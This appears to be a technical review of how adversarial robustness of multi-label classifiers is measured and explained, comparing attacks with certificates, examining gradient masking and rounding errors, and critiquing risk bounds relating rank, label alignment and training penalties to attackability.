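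DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, was first reported to be 70.64% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later estimates of 46.84% and 45.83%.

Zhang and colleagues show how much the result for a single classifier can depend on the attack. They attacked the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence on 100 CIFAR-10 images, improving the attack step by step while keeping the $L_\infty$ budget at 8/255.

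| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy without the step that masks gradients | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Every row gives an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy. An assessor who stopped at AutoAttack would have overestimated that accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

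Rounding error can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident in training that they often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The attack then computed gradients of zero, and a modified loss fixed the problem. GASE could have the same problem because it uses probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a raw score of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so the usual gradient formula, which includes the factor $p(1-p)$, gives 0.

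A common test for masking is to increase the number of attack steps. For the classifier in *MemLoss* (2025), accuracy under PGD was 52.23% after 40 steps and 52.10% after 1,000. The small difference suggests that 40 steps were enough, but it can't rule out masking, because in the rounding example 1,000 steps achieve no more than one step does.

Zhang and colleagues used a more demanding test from earlier work. They replaced the classifier's last layer and retrained it to ensure that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation. The attack passed this test only 60% of the time. An assessor could adapt the test to several labels by ensuring that each input has a nearby point with, say, six wrong labels, and checking whether the search finds all six.

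*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no unified procedure for detecting gradient masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems.

### How certificates go wrong

A sound certificate gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, but that bound can be far above the true value. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, Jiang and colleagues could certify 56.6% of CIFAR-10 images for a network trained with certification in mind, but only 10.2% for one trained on PGD attacks. They don't give accuracy under attack alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from weaker robustness and how much from looser bounds.

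Looser bounds are probably part of the explanation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certified training as minimising an upper bound. It notes that adversarially trained networks often do well against attacks but are hard to verify. Certified training makes proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. A developer can therefore improve either published figure without improving the true worst case by the same amount.

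Certificates based on random sampling can also be false. Jia and colleagues certify each of 500 images with 99.9% confidence. To have the same confidence that all 500 certificates are correct, they would have to divide the permitted failure probability by 500. With 20 labels, 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, this would modestly reduce the largest radius that a separate certificate for one label can reach, from 1.17 to 1.07.

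Rounding can invalidate a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. Suppose a program computes the score $h(x) = (10^8 + x) - 10^8 - 1$ in 32-bit arithmetic, which can represent only multiples of 8 near $10^8$. The unperturbed input is $x = 5$ and the budget is 1.5. In exact arithmetic the score is $x - 1$, which is at least 2.5 for every permitted input, so a verifier would certify the label. But at $x = 3.5$ the program rounds $10^8 + x$ down to $10^8$ and returns −1. At $x = 5$ it rounds up and returns 7, so a test on the unperturbed input would not reveal the problem. An attack on the program could find this failure and contradict the certificate.

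### How large the gap is in practice

No multi-label study seems to have published both attack and certification results for the same classifier, inputs and perturbation budget. The best evidence comes from single-label classifiers, such as the six image networks in the 2026 verification benchmark. For each image, the verifier α,β-CROWN found a proof, found a counterexample or ran out of time.

The standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 correctly classified 83.5% of images before any attack. The verifier certified 66.0% and timed out on 6.6%. If it found counterexamples for the rest, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, the share of images with no known attack. The same calculation gives the following ranges for all six networks.

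| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Network | Certified | No known attack | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.0% | 72.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 74.6% | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.5% | 36.8% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 35.9% | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.8% | 30.2% | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 32.4% | 4.0 |

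At 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide network has more images with no known attack. The ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, so these results don't show which network is more robust. At 8/255, the certified and empirical results are close enough to give the robust accuracy almost exactly.

These gaps are probably smaller than most assessors should expect, because the networks are small and their training made them easy to certify.

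*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) measures the gap between certified and empirical perturbation sizes for a network that predicts a number from images of handwritten digits. On the same samples, the smallest successful PGD perturbation was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, and the ratio was mostly between 2 and 5. The average excludes 18 samples for which PGD found no successful perturbation within the search limit. The paper treats the gap as a sign that the certificates are conservative, but a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations.

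Other comparisons use figures measured on different sets of inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points between attacked and certified results, but the attacked figure covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, while the certified figure covers all inputs. This difference alone can inflate the gap. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of inputs and an attack succeeds on a tenth of those. Its accuracy under attack is 90% on the inputs it originally got right, but 72% on all inputs. If its certified accuracy is 60%, the gap is 30 points using the first figure and 12 using the second.

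The norms also differ, since the attack has an $L_\infty$ budget and the certificate has an $L_2$ radius of the same numerical value. The paper acknowledges this and calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also plots certified $L_2$ accuracy against attacked $L_\infty$ accuracy and attributes part of the gap to the difference in norms.

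Jiang and colleagues tested how much $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ perturbations overlap by running PGD on an ordinary digit classifier with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and, separately, an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. All 9,984 of the $L_\infty$ perturbations exceeded the $L_2$ budget, so an $L_2$ certificate at 0.5 would have covered none of them. Of the $L_2$ perturbations, 98.95% exceeded the $L_\infty$ budget.

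### Why published multi-label figures can't be subtracted

GASE, MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX measure different things, so subtracting one of GASE's attacked figures from a certified figure for MultiGuard or PatchDEMUX does not give the gap between certified and empirical results.

| | GASE | MultiGuard | PatchDEMUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Base classifier with thresholds | Vote over noisy copies, returning $k$ labels | Base classifier with masking |
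| Threat | $L_2$ perturbation | $L_2$ perturbation | One patch with any content |
| Quantity | Labels flipped or wrong | True labels that stay in the top $k$ | Precision and recall |
| Bound on the damage | Lower | Upper | Upper |

Yang and colleagues' second paper gives an average GASE count of 10.8 labels on VOC2012 at a budget of 10. MultiGuard's certified results on VOC2007 imply at most about 2.5 wrong labels per image at a budget of 0.5. These results don't contradict each other, even though the first figure is about four times the certified limit, because the classifiers, images and budgets are all different.

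Using the same dataset would not make the certified results of PatchDEMUX and MultiGuard comparable. Jacob and colleagues also tested PatchDEMUX on VOC2007, where its certified average precision is 56.0%. But on a 384-by-384 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a patch covering 2% of the area can produce a change with an $L_2$ norm of up to about 94, far more than MultiGuard's budget allows. MultiGuard's attacker can change pixels across the whole image, which a patch attacker cannot do. Because neither threat includes the other, neither certificate implies anything about the other method's attacker.

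The papers also average recall differently. Jia and colleagues compute recall for each image and then take the mean, while Jacob and colleagues compute it once over the pooled labels of all images. Suppose one image has a single true label, which is certified, and another has four, none of them certified. The first method gives a certified recall of 50% and the second gives 20%.

Testing PatchDEMUX against existing attacks would show how loose its certificate is. Jacob and colleagues argue that they don't need such tests because the certificate holds against every patch. They are right about the guarantee, but without these tests the only upper bound on worst-case performance is the performance on unperturbed images, since an attacker can always choose to change nothing. On COCO, PatchDEMUX's average precision is 85.3% on unperturbed images and at least 44.9% under attack, so the true worst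 case could be anywhere in that 40-point range.

The linear creepware classifier of Yang and colleagues would suit a proper multi-label comparison, because an assessor could check the certified and empirical bounds against the exact answer for the same apps and budgets.

### What a reader needs to check a result

Attacks and certificates are not equally easy to check. A reader who has the classifier and the perturbed input can measure the perturbation and count the wrong labels without knowing how the attack works. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this routinely, by saving the perturbed inputs to disk and scoring them with a separate program. Checking a certificate usually means running the verifier again. A report of attackability should therefore state:

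- **The classifier as deployed**, including its thresholds, any preprocessing, noise or masks, and the arithmetic precision.
- **The test inputs**, how the assessor selected them, and whether they include inputs with errors before the attack.
- **The norm, budget and scale**, and any limits on which inputs are valid.
- **The output event**, such as wrong labels, changed labels or true labels lost from the top $k$, with the result at a budget of zero.
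- **The attack**, with its loss, steps, restarts and method of choosing labels, how it handles randomness, and the results of tests for gradient masking.
- **The certificate**, with the software version, time limit, number of timeouts and allowance for rounding. If it is statistical, the report should also say whether the confidence level applies to each input or to the whole test set.
- **Both bounds for every input**, along with the averages and their sampling error.

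For the three-label example, such a report could be very short, and a reader could check its claims with a calculator. It would list the three scores, the true labels, the input and the $L_2$ budget of 1.1. The perturbation $(-1.01, -0.35)$ has size 1.07 and gives scores of −0.01, 0.65 and −0.018, so at least two labels can be wrong. The spectral-norm bound proves that no more than two can be wrong.

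## What makes a classifier more attackable

In two 2021 papers, Yang and colleagues prove upper bounds on the adversarial risk and treat the quantities in each bound as causes of attackability. These are mainly the rank and size of the weights in the first bound, and the alignment of the label boundaries in the second. The two explanations partly conflict, because forcing the weights to a low rank aligns the label boundaries.

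### The first bound, term by term

Theorem 1 in the first paper by Yang and colleagues is about linear classifiers. The loss at an input is the distance between the true labels and the scores, $\|y - h(x)\|_2$. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the average worst-case loss on the $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + 96\sqrt{\frac{\mu_x\Lambda q(1+\mu_x\Lambda)}{n}} + \frac{12\sqrt{\pi}\,C_h(m+2\mu_x)}{\sqrt n} + (m+\Lambda\mu_x)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

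$$\hat R(h) \le \text{ordinary training loss} + C_h\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the largest size of a legal input, $\Lambda$ is a limit on the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and $q$ is the rank of that matrix.

- **Training loss.** A classifier that fits its unperturbed training data badly starts with a high bound.
- **Budget times spectral norm.** $C_h$ is the spectral norm or 1, whichever is larger. The spectral norm limits how far the attacker can move the scores.
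- **Rank.** This is the number of independent directions in the input that affect the scores. At rank 1, every score is a multiple of the same quantity.
- **Number of labels.** More labels increase the last two terms.
- **Sample size.** The last three terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The attack budget $\varepsilon$ appears only in the term $C_h\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues show in their supplement that the rank term is the same without an attacker. Rank therefore affects how well training results carry over to new inputs, whether or not anyone attacks the classifier.

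The theorem adapts a single-label result by Tu and colleagues. In that result, the attacker adds one term proportional to the budget and another that depends on the range of the inputs and labels, and neither term contains the rank.

### The bound on Creepware

Yang and colleagues trained on half of the 966 Creepware apps, so $n = 483$. This example also uses $m = 16$, 95% confidence and the most favourable rank, 1, with $\mu_x$, $\Lambda$ and $C_h$ set to 1.

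| Added term | Value |
|---|---|
| Rank | 6.2 |
| Labels and input size | 17.4 |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **24.5** |

The true label vector has length $\sqrt{16} = 4$, and the norm limits keep the score vector's length at or below 1. The loss on an unperturbed input is therefore always between 3 and 5, and an attack can raise the upper limit only to $5 + \varepsilon$. The bound adds 24.5 to a training loss of at least 3, so it is too loose to improve on that limit. It would start to do so at about 73,000 training apps.

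Some of the excess is easy to remove. Two label vectors can be at most $2\sqrt{16} = 8$ apart, but the theorem allows for a distance of 16. The largest loss is 5, but the theorem allows for 17. Correcting both values reduces the total to 16.1.

The proof also has a gap, which makes the printed bound too small. Yang and colleagues measure how many different classifiers training could produce by using a lemma about the outputs of one fixed matrix of rank $q$, but the proof needs to cover every matrix that training could have chosen. Even a rank-1 matrix has $d + m - 1$ free parameters for $d$ input features, so the bound should depend on the number of features. Tu and colleagues' own bound for a single linear classifier does, through a term proportional to $\sqrt d$.

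A different argument gives a much tighter bound. A perturbation within the budget moves the score vector by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$, so it raises the loss by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$. The adversarial risk is then at most the ordinary risk plus $\Lambda\varepsilon$, so only the ordinary risk still needs to be bounded.

For that, one can use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random signs. *Top-K Pairwise Ranking* (2024) gives a limit of $\Lambda_F\,\mu_x\sqrt{m/n}$ for classifiers of this kind, where $\Lambda_F$ limits the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The vector contraction inequality, which *ProML* (2026) uses for its own multi-label bound, converts this into a limit for the loss at the cost of a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The result is

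$$R(h) \le \text{ordinary training loss} + \Lambda\varepsilon + 2\sqrt2\,\Lambda_F\,\mu_x\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the 2 in the last term is the width of the range from 3 to 5. With the same numbers, the last two terms add up to 0.63.

Lowering the rank improves this bound only if it also lowers the Frobenius norm. If all 16 singular values of the weights are at the limit of 1, $\Lambda_F$ is 4 and the two terms come to 2.17, which is again too large to be useful. *ProML* lists input size, predictor norm, number of labels, sample size and a parameter of the method as the factors in its bound, but not rank. In *Feature-Label Modal Alignment for Robust Partial Multi-Label Learning* (2026), the number of labels enters through the squared loss, whose sensitivity to the scores grows in proportion to that number. Both results are for unperturbed data.

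### What a loose upper bound can say about causes

Lowering the rank from 16 to 1 reduces the added terms in Theorem 1 from 43.1 to 24.5. Both figures are far above the highest value the true risk can take, so the true risk could still rise, fall or stay the same. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give loose bounds, because it always assumes the worst distribution within the permitted distance.

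A loose bound can still be a good predictor, but it takes an experiment to show that it is. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, trained small networks with different ranks and found a correlation of 0.947 between their own bound and the measured increase in loss under attack. Yang and colleagues measured how many labels an attacker could flip but didn't compare these counts with values of their bound.

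The loss in Theorem 1 also limits the number of errors only loosely. Each wrong label adds at least 1 to the squared distance between labels and scores, so the number of errors can't exceed the square of the loss. In the Creepware example the loss is at least 3, so even a perfect bound on it would still allow nine errors. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (2026) proves related bounds for unperturbed data, which limit the loss one cares about in terms of the loss used in training. A similar result for the worst-case number of errors would be more useful here than a smaller constant in Theorem 1.

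Yang and colleagues use the GASE count to estimate $\hat R(h)$, but the count can't replace $\hat R(h)$ in the inequality, even with the loss changed to match, because the replacement must be an upper bound, such as a certificate. Suppose an attacker can cause eight errors per training app, GASE finds four, and the added terms come to 1. The theorem then limits the risk to 9, but substituting the GASE count would give a limit of 5, which may be too low.

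With a certificate for the held-out Creepware test apps, the Hoeffding margin of 1.6 labels replaces all the added terms.

### The version for networks

Theorem 2 extends the bound to networks with $L$ layers. It replaces the spectral norm with the product of all the layers' spectral norms and the steepest slopes of their activation functions. For example, five layers with spectral norm 2 and slopes of 1 multiply the budget by 32. This product is often a loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The rank term sums the layers' ranks, each weighted by the layer's width and norm, so it grows in proportion to the rank instead of its square root.

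The numbers are worse than in the linear case. For a final layer alone, with 20 outputs, trained on the 8,562 images in half of VOC2012 and with all norms set to 1, the rank term is about 21 at rank 1 and 415 at rank 20. These values come from the formula in the supplement, which differs slightly from the one in the main text. Both are larger than the loss can be, since it can't exceed 9 if the outputs lie between −1 and 1.

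### The second bound and label alignment

In their second paper, published at the machine learning conference ECML PKDD in 2021, Yang and colleagues switch to the hinge loss, $\sum_j \max\{0,\ 1 - y_j h_j(x)\}$. A wrong label adds at least 1 to it, so a limit on the hinge loss is also a limit on the number of errors. For a linear classifier with weight vectors $w_j$, the new bound is

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{CMI}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{W}\,(\ell + C_{W,z}\,\varepsilon)^2\Big]},$$

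$$C_{W,z} = \max_{S}\Big\|\sum_{j\in S} y_j w_j\Big\|_2,$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of labels and $z$ is an input with its true labels.

To define conditional mutual information (CMI), examples are drawn in $n$ pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which one goes into the training set. CMI measures how much the trained classifier reveals about the tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. It is zero if the learner ignores its data, and $n\ln 2$ if the learner memorises the data, because the classifier then reveals every toss. At $n\ln 2$, the square root is at least 1.18 times the average worst-case loss allowed by the formula, which makes the bound useless. Yang and colleagues give no CMI values for their trained classifiers, so readers can't tell from the paper where they fall between these extremes.

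The other factor, $C_{W,z}$, is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can lower the total margin of any set of labels. For $m$ labels whose weight vectors all have length 1, it is $m$ if the vectors $y_j w_j$ point the same way and $\sqrt m$ if they are perpendicular to each other. With 16 labels, these values are 16 and 4.

This term is useful even at a single input, because the worst-case hinge loss is at most the ordinary hinge loss plus $C_{W,z}\varepsilon$. In the three-label example, the ordinary hinge loss is 0, and the longest sum of weight vectors has length 2.41, as found earlier. At a budget of 1.1, the hinge loss therefore can't exceed 2.65, which proves that at most two labels can be wrong and matches the exact answer.

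Yang and colleagues derive a trade-off from the two factors. A classifier that captures the correlation between labels has aligned boundaries. They argue that alignment makes the weights less uncertain, which lowers CMI and improves accuracy on new data, but that it also raises $C_{W,z}$ and lets one perturbation flip more labels. In *To Encourage or to Restrict*, Zhuo Yang advises encouraging the use of label dependency for accuracy and restricting it for robustness.

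The attack half of this argument follows from the geometry, but the accuracy half is weaker. Uncertainty falls when one weight vector can be predicted from another, even if the two point in different directions. If training always produced a second vector equal to the first rotated by 90 degrees, the pair would be exactly as uncertain as two identical vectors, but $C_{W,z}$ for two labels would be 1.41 instead of 2. The bound therefore doesn't prove that greater accuracy requires less robustness, though the data may still lead to that trade-off when two labels nearly always occur together.

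Multi-label classifiers still routinely use correlations between labels. The survey *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026) describes methods that build a table of label relations by hand, learn one during training, or compute a new one for each image. Attackers can use the same relations. Ma, Zheng and colleagues designed the attack in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* around them because earlier attacks made little use of correlation and needed larger perturbations than necessary. However, *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* reports that naively combining perturbations made for separate labels fails to attack those labels together.

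### Low rank makes boundaries line up

The advice to lower the rank and the advice to avoid alignment can't both be right in every case. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, the spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the nuclear norm is their sum. We can compare two classifiers, each with 16 labels and weight vectors of length 1. In both, all the labels apply and every score is 1.

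| | Perpendicular weights | Parallel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm | 1 | 4 |
| Nuclear norm | 16 | 4 |
| $C_{W,z}$ | 4 | 16 |
| $L_2$ budget that reaches all 16 boundaries | 4 | 1 |

The parallel classifier has the lowest possible rank and a quarter of the nuclear norm, but an attacker can flip all its labels with a quarter of the budget. Low rank helps in Theorem 1 only if the spectral norm doesn't rise enough to offset it.

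Barsbey and colleagues tested this on networks that give a single answer. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, penalizing the nuclear norm of its first layer and rescaling the layer at every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations lined up with the few directions that the layer stretched most. In further experiments, they made networks compressible in other ways, and the loss of robustness persisted under adversarial training.

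They also studied a penalty that removes whole neurons, without the rescaling. The penalty makes the classifier less attackable by shrinking the weights, but it also concentrates them in fewer neurons, which has the opposite effect. In their experiments, the effect of concentration eventually outweighed that of shrinking.

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar loss of robustness in larger image networks. On aerial photographs, low-rank training removed 95% of one network's parameters and barely changed its ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under a one-step $L_2$ attack fell from 55.0% to 43.4%. A penalty that kept the singular values close to each other raised it to 53.3%. The direction of the effect depends on the attack, since low-rank versions of some networks did better than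 the originals under another attack, which mixes images.

In language models, by contrast, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that low-rank versions lose less accuracy under attack. It attributes this to the removal of small singular values, which lowers the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one). Schotthöfer and colleagues also use the condition number to explain why their low-rank networks did worse, since low-rank training raised it from 1.97 to 3.38 in the layer they examined. The condition number can't fully explain what makes a multi-label classifier more attackable, because both classifiers in the table have a condition number of 1.

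These experiments suggest that rank itself does not make a classifier more attackable. How strongly the weights respond in their most sensitive directions, relative to the margins, matters more. None of the 2025 experiments counted flipped labels in a multi-label classifier, so that evidence has to come from the 2021 papers.

### Penalising the nuclear norm

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers with increasingly strong nuclear-norm penalties. In the image networks, they penalized only the final layer. The table combines GASE counts from the second paper with accuracy on unperturbed inputs from the first, assuming that the same penalty produced much the same classifier in both. The GASE budgets are 0.5 for Creepware, 10 for VOC2012 and 2 for the satellite images in Planet.

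| Dataset | Penalty | Labels flipped | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0 | 13.5 | 0.760 | 0.662 |
| | 0.0001 | 10.8 | 0.764 | 0.646 |
| | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.752 | 0.620 |
| | 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.600 | 0.343 |
| VOC2012 | 0 | 10.8 | 0.827 | 0.736 |
| | 0.001 | 9.3 | 0.825 | 0.736 |
| | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.819 | 0.709 |
| | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.602 | 0.143 |
| Planet | 0 | 13.1 | 0.822 | 0.361 |
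| | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.819 | 0.347 |
| | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.695 | 0.192 |

The strongest penalties cut the counts by 46% to 68%, but part of that reduction may come from classifiers that had stopped assigning rare labels.

It is easy to see how that could happen. Most classifiers add a constant to each score, and for a rare label the constant is usually negative. Take a label with score $w \cdot x - 0.5$, where $w$ has length 1, and an input with $w \cdot x = 0$. The boundary is 0.5 away. If the penalty shrinks $w$ to a tenth of its length and leaves the constant alone, the distance becomes 5. But no input of size 1 or less can now get a score above −0.4, so the classifier never assigns the label to such an input. (Without the constant, shrinking all the weights by the same factor would move no boundary at all.)

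The macro-F1 scores fit this explanation at the strongest settings. On VOC2012, a macro-F1 of 0.143 over 20 labels means the individual F1 scores add up to about 2.9. That total could come from three labels recognised almost perfectly and 17 never recognised, or from four labels scoring about 0.7 and 16 scoring zero.

The weaker penalties reduced the count with little loss of macro-F1. On Creepware, a penalty of 0.001 cut the count from 13.5 to 6.9, which is 72% of the total reduction, and lowered macro-F1 by only 0.04. On VOC2012 and Planet, a penalty of 0.01 produced about 40% of the total reduction and lowered macro-F1 by less than 0.03. The rest came with the strongest penalty, where macro-F1 collapsed. So the loss of rare labels may explain more than half of the improvement on the two image datasets, but probably a much smaller part on Creepware.

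A direct answer would require each label's recall before the attack, and separate counts of the labels that the attacker added and removed. If the classifier had stopped assigning rare labels, false additions of those labels should fall along with their recall. Reporting each classifier's rank, spectral norm and boundary distances would also help, since the penalty changes all of them at once. The experiments show that the penalty lowers the GASE count, but without these figures they don't show that low rank is the reason.

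### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed inputs. This aims to reduce the worst-case training loss $\hat R(h)$ in Theorem 1, or at least the part of it that the training attack finds, but does not address the complexity terms.

Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training alone made little difference to the number of flipped labels. The nuclear-norm penalty had a larger effect, and combining the two worked better than either one. They conclude that the low-rank constraint has the stronger impact, but the comparison is uneven because adversarial training hardly changed accuracy on unperturbed inputs, while the strongest penalties severely reduced it. A fairer test would compare the flips at equal clean accuracy. On VOC2012, that would rule out the penalty of 0.1, and the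 largest remaining reduction would be from 10.8 to 8.5 flipped labels.

*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs and widens the differences between classes. That work concerns classifiers that give each input a single label, but the same pattern would be easy to miss in a multi-label average, where a few common labels can improve while rare ones get worse. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) is more favourable. It applies adversarial training to a multi-label classifier that names the actions in photographs, partly to smooth the decision boundaries, and reports that standard one-step and multi-step attacks are effective for this purpose.

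### Training against the alignment of labels

The second paper by Yang and colleagues uses SAE, the budget-free attackability score, as a training penalty. The version for training is

$$\hat\phi(x) = \max_S\Big\|\sum_{j\in S}\frac{y_j\nabla h_j(x)}{\max(e^{y_jh_j(x)},\ 0.01)}\Big\|_2 .$$

The attackability measure is large when the gradients are long, when they point in directions that let one perturbation damage several labels, and when the margins are small. Labels with smaller margins get more weight. A label on its boundary has weight 1, one that is right by a margin of 2 has weight 0.14, and one that is wrong by 2 has weight 7.4. The constant 0.01 caps the weights at 100.

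They compared this penalty with several alternatives. One penalises the nuclear norm, and another penalises $C_{W,z}$, which accounts for alignment but ignores the margins. A third uses the same margin weights as SAE but ignores alignment, because it adds up a separate penalty for each label. The table shows micro-F1 under attack.

| Dataset and $L_2$ budget | No penalty | Nuclear norm | $C_{W,z}$ | Each label separately | SAE |
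|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VOC2012, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Planet, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The Creepware row is the most informative because the classifier is linear, so all the penalties act on the same weights. Penalising alignment without margins gives 0.43, penalising margins without alignment gives 0.44, and penalising both gives 0.53. This is the best evidence in either paper that alignment has its own effect.

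Yang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty from 17 powers of ten. They report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed inputs only for SAE on Creepware, so the alternatives to SAE may have sacrificed less accuracy. They also describe no check for gradient masking, which a penalty on gradients could cause in the image networks.

The classifiers are still far from robust. When the budget rises to 0.2 on Creepware and 1 on the image datasets, micro-F1 with SAE training falls to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.13. Without a penalty, it is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.06.

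The downside on Creepware appeared in a separate experiment, where Yang and colleagues strengthened the SAE penalty in steps at a budget of 0.05. They measured alignment as the average absolute cosine between the labels' weight vectors.

| SAE penalty | Alignment | Clean micro-F1 | Attacked micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 | Attacked macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
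| Weakest | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Strongest | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

As the penalty grew, alignment and clean accuracy fell and accuracy under attack rose, as the trade-off predicts. But the weight vectors were never closely aligned. The alignment score is an average that includes each vector's cosine with itself, which is always 1, so 16 perpendicular vectors would score 0.0625. The average cosine between the vectors of different labels fell from about 0.18 to 0.06. For weight vectors of length 1, $C_{W,z}$ can't exceed the number of labels times the square root of the alignment score. This limit fell from 7.7 to 5.5, compared with 16 for parallel vectors and 4 for perpendicular ones.

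Most pairs of labels were therefore close to perpendicular from the start, yet GASE could flip 13.5 of the 16 labels in the unpenalised classifier at a budget of 0.5. Short distances to the boundaries probably explain more of this classifier's attackability than alignment does, although a few of the 120 pairs could be closely aligned without raising the average much.

The strongest penalty reduces the gap between micro-F1 on unperturbed and attacked apps from 0.42 to 0.17, and about three quarters of the reduction comes from better performance under attack. The macro-F1 gap falls from 0.33 to 0.04, but more than two thirds of the reduction comes from worse performance on unperturbed apps.
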